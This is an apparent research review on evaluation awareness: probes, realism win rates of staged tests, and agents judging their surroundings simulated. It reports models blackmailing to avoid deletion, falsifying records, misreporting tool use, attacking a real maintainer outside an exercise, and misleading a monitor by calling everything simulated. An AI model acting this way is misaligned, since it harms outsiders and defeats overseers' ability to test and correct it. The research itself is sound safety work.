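*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes such probes for six open-weight models, built from 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair stated that the model was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The probe's direction *v* is the average difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of prompt. A new prompt's score is *a*·*v*, where *a* is the model's activation at the prompt's last token. At the best layer of each model, the score separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUC above 0.7.

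The probe's score hardly predicted whether the models expressed suspicion in their answers. Over 1,000 prompts, the rank correlation between the two never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction. These low correlations are weaker evidence of a disconnect between the two than they seem, because the models rarely expressed suspicion. If 5% of answers contain any, even a probe that ranked all of those answers first would reach a correlation of only about 0.38.

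Like several models in the study by Nayan and colleagues, a probe may react to a prompt's format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and casual chats, then rewrote real users' requests as multiple-choice or word problems. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests and missed every test prompt written in a conversational style. After training on all four combinations of format and purpose, it mislabelled 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised every conversational test prompt. But the conversational test prompts all came from a single dataset, so the improved probe may have learned to recognise that dataset.

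A probe can also find information that the model uses little. Nayan and colleagues found strong probe signals in 35 models, but adding the probe's direction to the activations at one layer in three of those models barely changed their behaviour.

To check such methods, researchers need to know when a model really believes it is in a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed this, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the activations before it appeared, using ten probes and two newer kinds of method, but none did so reliably.

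The symbol is an imperfect label, though. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 0.2% of answers to a set of agent scenarios where 13.5% of the original model's answers had expressed suspicion. The experiment is therefore mostly about recognising exam questions, and it says little about whether activations could be used to detect that an agent has noticed a contradictory directory listing.

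### Comparing a test with a real session

In a paired comparison, a judge reads one transcript from a test and one from real use and decides which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the test. If *N* is the number of real transcripts and *x*ⱼ is 1 when the judge prefers the test to real transcript *j* and 0 otherwise, then

*w* = (1/*N*) Σ *x*ⱼ.

At a win rate of 50%, this judge does no better than guessing. Every pair contains one test, so a judge that labels everything a test gains no advantage. The win rate can rise gradually as the environment improves. An AUC of 0.83 corresponds to a win rate of roughly 17%.

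The win rate also limits how similar tests and real use can be. Let *δ* again be the total variation distance between the two kinds of transcript. By the result of Lanzenberger and Maurer, we can think of each transcript as giving no information about its source with probability 1 − *δ*. In a share (1 − *δ*)² of pairs neither transcript helps, and the judge gets half of those wrong by guessing. Even the best judge therefore loses at least (1 − *δ*)²/2 of the pairs, which means that

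*δ* ≥ 1 − √(2*w*).

A win rate of 5% implies a distance of at least 0.68. A win rate of 30% implies a distance of at least 0.23, though a better judge might find a larger one.

Better judges find more differences between tests and real use, as Ahlqvist and colleagues showed by having each target model judge tests of itself. With ordinary Petri tests, the win rate was 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. Haiku could evidently tell the two kinds of transcript apart to some extent, but was mistaken about which kind was real. A win rate far above 50% is therefore as much a sign of a difference as one far below it.

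The choice of real transcripts matters just as much. If they are all short chats and the test is a long agent task, the judge can identify the test from that difference alone, without knowing anything about tests. Kissane and colleagues saw signs of this when they asked a judge to find one test among many real transcripts. Partly for that reason, they preferred to pair each test with one real transcript, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

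In a paired comparison, the judge sees a whole transcript and knows that one of the two is a test. An agent at work has neither advantage, so Ahlqvist and colleagues treat paired comparison as closer to an upper bound on what a model notices. They treat spoken suspicion as a lower bound. A builder who can use only two measures should probably choose these.

### Real prompts, tools and code

Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's simulator model an indexed, browsable collection of real instructions, tools and code to use instead of inventing its own. If the scenario involved plotting software, for example, the simulator model could find the code of Matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, and build the test around a bug that had occurred there.

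They tried this on five scenarios designed to tempt a model to cheat. The user asks the target model to make a failing test pass without changing the tests, which are small programs that check the code. One check is impossible to satisfy, so the target model must either admit that it can't finish or break the instruction. Sonnet 4.5 served as simulator model, target model and judge. The team ran each scenario ten times with each set-up. The comparison transcripts were real Claude Code sessions.

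The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, which by the formula above lowers the smallest possible distance between the tests and real sessions from 0.70 to 0.19. Codebases less closely related to the scenario worked almost as well, although the simulator model more often ignored them and generated its own.

For one scenario, the team examined the judge's reasoning when it correctly identified the test. With the library, complaints that the transcript was "too clean" were much less common, and mentions of unrealistic users and artificial pressure were also less common, but mentions of inconsistent tool results were slightly more common. A real codebase has many more files than an invented one, and the simulator model still has to keep its replies consistent with all of them. Fixing one sign of a test can therefore make another more common, so a builder who adds real code should also consider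 running it.

Greater realism didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic version, but the error bars were wide. The experiment could only have detected a large effect. With 50 runs of each version and cheating in about half of them, even a difference of 19 percentage points would fall just short of significance. With a win rate of 32.8%, a model could also still recognise many of the tests.

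The library helped little in a more dramatic scenario, in which the target model learns that a newer version is about to replace it and can prevent its own shutdown. Even with real prompts, tools and code, the win rate was close to 0%. Rewriting the scenario around a detailed machine-learning project raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the library raised it only to 19.3%, with the task still the main sign of a test.

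Some of that low score may come from the judge rather than the scenario. When the team paired real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick conversations with harmful requests as the tests, even though real people had made those requests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did this less. The comparison should therefore include alarming real conversations, if any exist.

The method has limits outside coding. Giving the simulator model examples of real messages brought no substantial improvement in scenarios about flattery, where the whole test is a single message from a user. The two sets of real transcripts were also small (25 and 30 sessions), and all the coding sessions in the first set came from one researcher's work.

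### The same task in a real and a staged environment

If the task alone can reveal a test, researchers have to hold it constant when they measure the environment. To do this, Souly and colleagues restaged their own staff's Claude Code tasks. They built the environment by recording the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and copying Claude Code's tools, instructions and way of managing long conversations.

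The most successful judge, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, picked out the restaged session in 62% of pairs, and most of the other judges were right less than half the time. Models questioned at the end of a session called it a test about equally often whether it was real or restaged. On the scenarios about sabotaging safety research, Sonnet 4.5 judged the new environment less test-like than ordinary Petri in 74% of pairs.

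The institute later expanded the sabotage test to 297 scenarios and ran it on four newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real sessions when asked. The tasks differed as well as the environments, so this result doesn't show whether newer models had found flaws in the staged environment itself.

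### Running the target model inside its real harness

In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues replaced the imitation of Claude Code with the program itself. Claude Code is a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and sends it reminders as it works. Their system, DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), starts a real harness and intercepts the messages between it and the target model. The target model then receives exactly the instructions and tool descriptions it would in real use, while the simulator model still plays the user and writes the tool results.

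The team compared DISH with ordinary Petri on 24 coding scenarios. They tested their other method, in which the simulator model revises each move with the target model's advice, on a broader set of 149 scenarios. The table shows the win rates, with each target model as its own judge.

| Target model | Petri, all scenarios | With revised moves | Petri, coding scenarios | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
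| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Only the DISH improvements for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant, and DISH didn't reduce spoken suspicion. Combining the two methods gave the best win rate for every model on the coding scenarios, but GPT-5.5's was only 9%. Most of these scenarios involve high stakes, such as a chance for the model to copy itself elsewhere, so the task again probably accounts for much of the gap.

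To remove the effect of the task, the team took the first message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, had the simulator model recreate the rest, and compared each recreated session with its original. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither DISH nor revised moves reached a win rate of 20%, and combining them was no better than the stronger one alone. So for these models, the environment itself still contains signs that it is a test.

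This result is less encouraging than the UK AISI's near-chance figure. The judges were newer, and each pair shared a task. Sharing a task seems to matter. When the team compared each restaged session with all 50 real ones instead of just its original, Sonnet 4.6 preferred even ordinary Petri's sessions 31% of the time. Differences between tasks probably distract the judge from details of the environment.

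The compute needed to revise moves limits the method's use. The version in the table generates four candidates for every move and revises each twice, which takes about as much compute as extending a test from 30 turns to 235. DISH has no such loop, but it can be used only where a harness exists, and the team tried each model only in its own developer's harness. In both methods, the simulator model still writes the tool results, so dangerous actions have no real effects, but invented values could still reveal the test.

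### Continuing real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method OpenAI published in July 2026 that uses real conversations instead of invented situations. The researchers take a conversation between a user and an existing model, cut it off just after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Everything the new model reads comes from the real conversation, except the results of any tools it calls.

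The researchers measured GPT-5.2's test awareness in three ways. When asked directly, a separate copy of the model classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The model's own reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of conventional alignment tests. Metagaming, or reasoning about how someone will check or grade the answer, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in more than 60% of the alignment tests. In simulated deployment, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, so the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in at most about 0.05% of replies.

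Similar levels of suspicion did not guarantee accurate predictions of behaviour. Before examining GPT-5.4's behaviour after release, the researchers predicted how often it would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

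To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations. If the error had come from changes in what users asked, it should have disappeared, but most of it remained. The likely cause was a mismatch between the simulation's software and the real service's software. Without such mismatches, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. An environment can look right to the model and still produce the wrong behaviour, so a builder needs to check more than the win rate.

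Agents are harder to simulate in this way, because one session may include hundreds of tool calls. An unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the damage the researchers were trying to predict, so they used a simulator model to supply the tool results for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. The simulator had four aids: the record of the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a searchable collection of past tool calls and results, and read-only access to network services. Together the aids raised the win rate from 11.6% to 49.5%.

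That is very close to chance, but the result is for one judge, GPT-5.4. The researchers alternated between improving the simulator model's instructions and the judge's over eight rounds, so the simulator model had repeated chances to adapt to this judge. They also chose sessions for which they had a complete copy of the code. Someone without such a copy would have to accept a lower win rate or build the missing pieces by hand.

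Privacy also limits which conversations the method can use. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve models, and it removed identifying information. It left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the estimates may not apply to them. Outside researchers can't access OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection whose contributors agreed to its release. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

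The method is weakest on rare events. If a disaster occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it. Old conversations also can't show how a model would use a tool that didn't exist at the time. To learn what a model does when it could copy itself to another server, a test builder must still invent that situation and accept that the task may reveal that it is a test.

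### A procedure for testing one shortcut

A builder can combine parts of these methods to find out how much a single shortcut reveals. Suppose the shortcut is having the simulator model invent the output of every command in a coding test, and the builder is considering instead running the commands in a container, an isolated environment on a real computer.

The builder first collects 50 ordinary coding sessions from colleagues who agree to share them. Ordinary tasks are best because an unusual task could itself reveal the test. The builder then runs the target model twice from the opening message of each session, once with invented output and once with the container, keeping the harness, instructions, date and length limit the same. If possible, the real sessions should also come from the target model, because the judge may otherwise recognise a different model's writing style.

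A strong judge then compares each of the two staged sessions with the real one for the same task. It sees every pair in both orders, because some models favour whichever transcript comes first. A staged session scores 1 if the judge prefers it both times, ½ if once and 0 if never. For task *i*, let *d*ᵢ be the score with the container minus the score with invented output. Suppose the results are as follows.

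| Change in score with the container | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| +1 | 9 |
| +½ | 8 |
| 0 | 27 |
| −½ | 4 |
| −1 | 2 |

The average change is 9/50 = 0.18, which would be the case if the win rate had risen from 16% to 34%. The standard deviation *s* of the changes is 0.50, so the 95% interval is

0.18 ± 2.01 × *s*/√50 = 0.18 ± 0.14.

The container therefore seems to raise the win rate by 4 to 32 percentage points. The calculation treats each task as one observation. Counting all 200 judgments as independent would give an interval of 6 to 30 points, which is too narrow because the two orders use the same transcripts.

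Detecting smaller effects takes far more data. With the same spread, the builder would need about 800 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 5 points. It therefore makes sense to start with the shortcuts that judges mention most often in their reasoning, even though those explanations may be wrong.

An average change near zero can mean that the shortcut is harmless, or that something more obvious hides its effect. If the simulated user writes in perfect paragraphs and the judge always notices, both versions will lose every comparison with real sessions, whatever the commands return. The builder can check for this by having the judge compare the two staged sessions directly. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that judges consistently preferred sessions with revised moves to ordinary Petri sessions, even where both usually lost to the real ones. But a preference between two staged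 sessions doesn't show that either is close to reality, and the team also found that some judges had circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A better remedy is to fix the obvious flaw and repeat the test.

Testing many shortcuts risks false discoveries. If a builder tests ten that make no difference, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to matter at the usual 95% confidence level. Picking the best of several versions exaggerates its quality for the same reason. When Ahlqvist and colleagues selected the most realistic of several branches for Sonnet 4.6, that branch's win rate was 26% on the comparisons they had used to choose it and 18% on others. The builder should set some tasks aside and use them only to confirm the final choice.

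The same procedure can be used for a robot simulator. Footage of a real robot replaces the coding sessions, and the two versions compared could be, for example, one with screen-space reflections and one with ray tracing.

Before adopting a repair, the builder should check whether it changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure, by running the actual safety scenario with and without the shortcut and comparing how often the target model misbehaves. If the true rates are 10% and 15%, about 680 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a repair raises the win rate but changes the misbehaviour rate by no more than a narrow margin, the computing time may be better used on more scenarios.

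If the target model behaves differently when its tools run in a container instead of being simulated, the cause may be tool failures rather than suspicion of a test. A container returns real error messages, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. A simulator model that rarely produces failures would then make the target model look safer than it is, even if the target model never suspected a test. Using the container would still be worthwhile in that case, provided that its tools fail about as often as they do in real use.

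## What agents do when they judge their surroundings simulated

An agent that decides its surroundings are fake may behave better or worse than usual, depending largely on what it thinks they are for.

### Safety tests, traps, puzzles and stories

In *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on three public sets of scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The largest set has 40 tasks. In one of them, a clinic needs complete patient records for an audit, but some data are missing, and the model can either admit this or make the data up. In another set, an AI office assistant learns that a manager is about to delete it and could use blackmail to prevent this.

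The third set is a guessing game. The model has 15 tries to find a number between 1 and 1,024, and 30% of the "higher" and "lower" answers are wrong. An honest player usually fails, because finding the number takes ten reliable yes-or-no answers, and these 15 answers give less information than two reliable ones. The model can also open a file that contains the number.

A judge model read Gemini's full reasoning in all 560 runs and recorded whether Gemini clearly treated the scenario as something other than what it was presented as, and if so, what. Gemini acted unethically less often than it did overall when it thought it was in a safety test or a trap, and more often when it thought it was in a puzzle, or in a simulation or role-play where it should play along. These differences partly offset each other, so its rate of unethical conduct was hardly lower in the runs where it clearly doubted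 the scenario than overall.

If a model takes a scenario for a safety test, the correct answer is to refuse, but if it takes the scenario for a puzzle, the correct answer is to find the trick. In one blackmail run, Gemini listed the manager's affair, the deadline and the unreachable chief executive, and called them "a classic puzzle setup" with blackmail as the solution. Overly convenient details can therefore push a model towards misconduct as well as away from it. In another run, Gemini held both interpretations at once. It recognised "a classic AI ethics test" but falsified the data anyway, remarking on how clever the puzzle was.

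The researchers point out that these results don't establish causation. A scenario that looks like a puzzle may also make cheating easier. When Gemini clearly suspected something, it was usually a safety test or a puzzle, so the results for traps and simulations rest on fewer runs. The tendency also varies between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably refused to act unethically in all three sets, while Kimi K2.5 showed some behaviour like Gemini's.

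The DeepMind researchers cite more direct evidence that awareness of a test can improve conduct, from Anthropic's tests of a Claude Opus model. The model misbehaved less when it said it was being tested, and it misbehaved more when Anthropic altered its activations to make such remarks rarer. This intervention gives better evidence than sorting finished runs by what the model wrote, although altering activations can have side effects.

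### A real person taken for a simulated one

Gemini was right that its scenarios were artificial, but in the UK AISI's July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 wrongly treated a real software maintainer as part of a hacking exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. The maintainer rejected the malicious code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

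The set-up contributed to the incident. The institute had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. But agents also targeted outsiders in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

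The institute's first report called the evidence about what the agent believed mixed. Anthropic had been more definite about similar incidents of its own, in which a configuration error connected hacking exercises to the internet although the prompts said there was no access. In July, it said Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew this explanation, writing that it shouldn't have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

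### Editing what the model had read

To test what Mythos 5's judgement depended on, Järviniemi and colleagues returned to a point in the incident just before a major step in the attack. They took the summary of earlier work the model relied on and removed words such as "persona", which wrongly presented real people as simulated. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that the attack would affect real people. A simulator model wrote all the tool results from then on, so the runs could not harm anyone.

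The researchers let Mythos 5 continue from each edited summary, and separately asked it direct questions about the same situation. With about four clarifications, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but when left to continue, it kept attacking in every run even with all 16. It usually stopped only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still continued in 3 of those 25 runs.

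Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Asking about harm may itself prompt a cautious answer, so the wording may explain part of the gap.

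Mythos 5 often answered that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers catalogued 15 types of invalid argument for this conclusion. The table lists some of them and the share of Mythos 5's answers that contained each.

| Argument that the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Computers in the exercise had looked up common internet services | 86% | Nothing linked these lookups to the maintainer |
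| The maintainer's page invited feedback or contributions | 49% | Human developers often do this |
| The exercise must have a reliable solution | 34% | It assumes that the attack is the intended solution |
| A real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider | 17% | Nobody had authorised this one |
| The maintainer was not on the list of forbidden targets | under 1% | The list would not name an unrelated stranger |

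The argument about authorisation starts from the sensible premise that the organisers wouldn't want an agent to attack a stranger, which is a good reason to stop. Mythos 5 instead assumed that the organisers wanted the attack and concluded that the maintainer couldn't be a stranger.

The maintainer was real, and readers are less likely to classify an argument as invalid if its conclusion is true, so it is less striking than it seems that every invalid argument favoured "simulated". A useful control would repeat the questions about a maintainer whom the organisers had invented. If Mythos 5 then made bad arguments that the person was real whenever this helped with the task, its errors would depend on which conclusion was useful. If it still leaned towards "simulated", the cause might be a general habit.

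Two further results suggest that the attack itself affected the answers. When the researchers asked after every turn, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave more invalid arguments. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the change. Opus 5 reviewed the tool results from these 25 runs and found that the results counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and supported a link in only one run.

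### Three explanations of the conduct

Mythos 5 may simply have drawn the wrong conclusion, or its drive to finish the task may have shaped that conclusion (motivated reasoning). It is also possible that the stated conclusion had little effect on the attack, and that the model would have continued regardless.

If a mistaken belief causes an attack, correcting the belief should stop it. Anthropic tested this on an unreleased model that had broken into a third party's system. The model backed off in every rerun in which Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and in none in which the inserted statement was that the internet was simulated. In reruns of Anthropic's incident where a tool result stated outright that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 also gave up its original plan, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do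 the same thing.

But less explicit evidence had little effect on how often Mythos 5 attacked, though it changed what the model wrote about the target. Anthropic edited a tool result from just before the model committed to attacking, to make the internet look more clearly real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it attacked in about 45% of reruns either way. This fits the explanation that the model's stated conclusion had little to do with whether it attacked, at least while some doubt remained.

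The evidence for motivated reasoning is that separate copies of the model, shown the same observations without the rest of the run, judged 79% of the tool results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had described evidence this way at only 1% of its actions. Part of this difference is reasonable, because the model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access. Suppose this justified odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation. Ten independent observations, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would bring those odds to about even, and the run lasted 1,881 actions. The prompt is therefore a weak justification for keeping that conclusion until the end.

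Whether an agent thinks its target is real may also matter less than whether it thinks it has permission. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Opus 4.7 attacked a company it correctly described as real. When asked, it usually said it was authorised. A business record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed how often it acted against the company's system (69% of reruns without the record, 67% with it). A notice forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

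Permission may have mattered for Mythos 5 too. The 16 clarifications had already said that the maintainer was real and out of scope, so the "DO NOT ATTACK" section mainly added an order. Orders also quickly became less effective. In Anthropic's reruns, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

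The experiments make it unlikely that Mythos 5 simply made a mistake, and they support the view that its reasoning was biased. They don't establish whether the biased conclusion led to the attack or only accompanied it. Most of the reruns began partway through a run, so the model may partly have been continuing what it had already started. Its answer to a direct question may also differ from the judgement it was using while it worked. For instance, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise.

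Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts with a tool that translates a model's activations into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the translation described those surroundings as real. Because the tool can produce false descriptions, Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence.

### A constructed example of false alarms

Even an agent that reasons without bias can often mistake real situations for tests if tests are rare. In this invented example, an agent recognises 95% of tests and wrongly labels 5% of real sessions as tests. The table shows the results over 100,000 sessions.

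| Sessions that are tests | Tests labelled as tests | Real sessions labelled as tests | Share of "test" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 5% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 32% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 98% |

The agent is equally accurate in every row, but when only 1% of sessions are tests, there are 99 real sessions for every test. The 5% of real sessions that it mislabels as tests therefore far outnumber the tests it recognises. For 95% of its "test" labels to be correct at that base rate, it could mislabel only about one real session in 2,000.

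The invented error rates are fairly close to those measured for GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. If 1% of that model's sessions were tests, about 84% of its "test" labels would again be wrong.

An agent may also start from the wrong base rate. Anthropic suggests its models may lean towards "simulated" when uncertain because many of their training environments are simulations. Suppose the agent in the example assumes that 90% of sessions are tests when the true figure is 1%. Even when the signs point to a real session, it will put the chance of a test at 32% instead of the correct 0.05% or so.

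These errors matter if the agent is less careful in sessions it labels as tests. If it causes damage in 10% of the sessions it labels this way, and 1% of all sessions are tests, it causes damage in 95 tests and 495 real sessions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude accordingly advises the model "to behave as if the consequences may be real" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

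### Interpreting the results of a test

A test gives a misleading rate of misconduct if the agent's conclusion about its surroundings affects its conduct and is more common in the test than in real use. Let *q* be the share of test runs in which the agent reaches this conclusion, and *u* the share of real sessions. Let *m* be the rate of misconduct when it reaches the conclusion and *n* the rate when it doesn't. The test then overstates misconduct by

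[*qm* + (1 − *q*)*n*] − [*um* + (1 − *u*)*n*] = (*q* − *u*)(*m* − *n*).

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real, and suspects its surroundings are fake in 60% of test runs but only 1% of real sessions. If it assumes the suspected fakes are harmless simulations and misbehaves in 30% of them, the test measures a misbehavior rate of 22%, although the real rate is about 10%. If it assumes they are safety tests and misbehaves in only 2% of them, the test measures about 5%.

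The two errors can also cancel out. If the agent takes its surroundings for a harmless simulation in 20% of runs and for a safety test in 50%, the measured rate is the correct 10%, but it would be wrong if that mixture changed. Google DeepMind's researchers therefore warn that a test of this kind may not give an upper or a lower limit on misconduct in real use.

Discarding the runs in which the agent says its surroundings are simulated does not correct for this if the agent reaches that conclusion because it is about to misbehave. In Anthropic's simulated reconstruction of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In all of the severely harmful runs, it treated its surroundings or the people in them as fake in its reasoning. Discarding those runs would reduce the measured rate of severe harm to zero.

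The same reasoning can mislead software that monitors agents. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the company's own incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Builders should therefore have a judge score the actions both with and without the agent's reasoning.

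Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the agent says it is in a simulation. How much the evidence counts depends on what the agent's instructions allowed. An agent that lies while playing a liar in a story has followed its instructions. GPT-6 Astra usually wrote that its tool results were fabricated, but it was still attacking targets outside the limits of its exercise. A tendency to treat serious situations as puzzles is itself a risk, because real work can also resemble a puzzle.

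Good conduct is just as hard to interpret when a model suspects a safety test. In the UK AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) similarly said that a sharp fall in observed misconduct by OpenAI's models could increase its concern, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

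Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 found internal signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, the published results don't show whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

A builder can measure the effect by keeping the scenario fixed and changing only what the model believes, either by editing the evidence or by altering the model's activations. Google DeepMind's researchers consider the second method more useful when a model has behaved well. Suppressing its suspicion of a test may then uncover misconduct. If a model has behaved badly and improves after the change, that is weak evidence that it would behave well in real use.

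Builders can also make misconduct easier to interpret by stating which targets are off limits and giving the agent a permitted way to stop. Anthropic tried this with the unreleased model, whose assigned target had shut down partway through the exercise. When the instructions allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every rerun within four turns of discovering the problem. Attacking outsiders is much stronger evidence of misalignment when the agent had a permitted way to stop.
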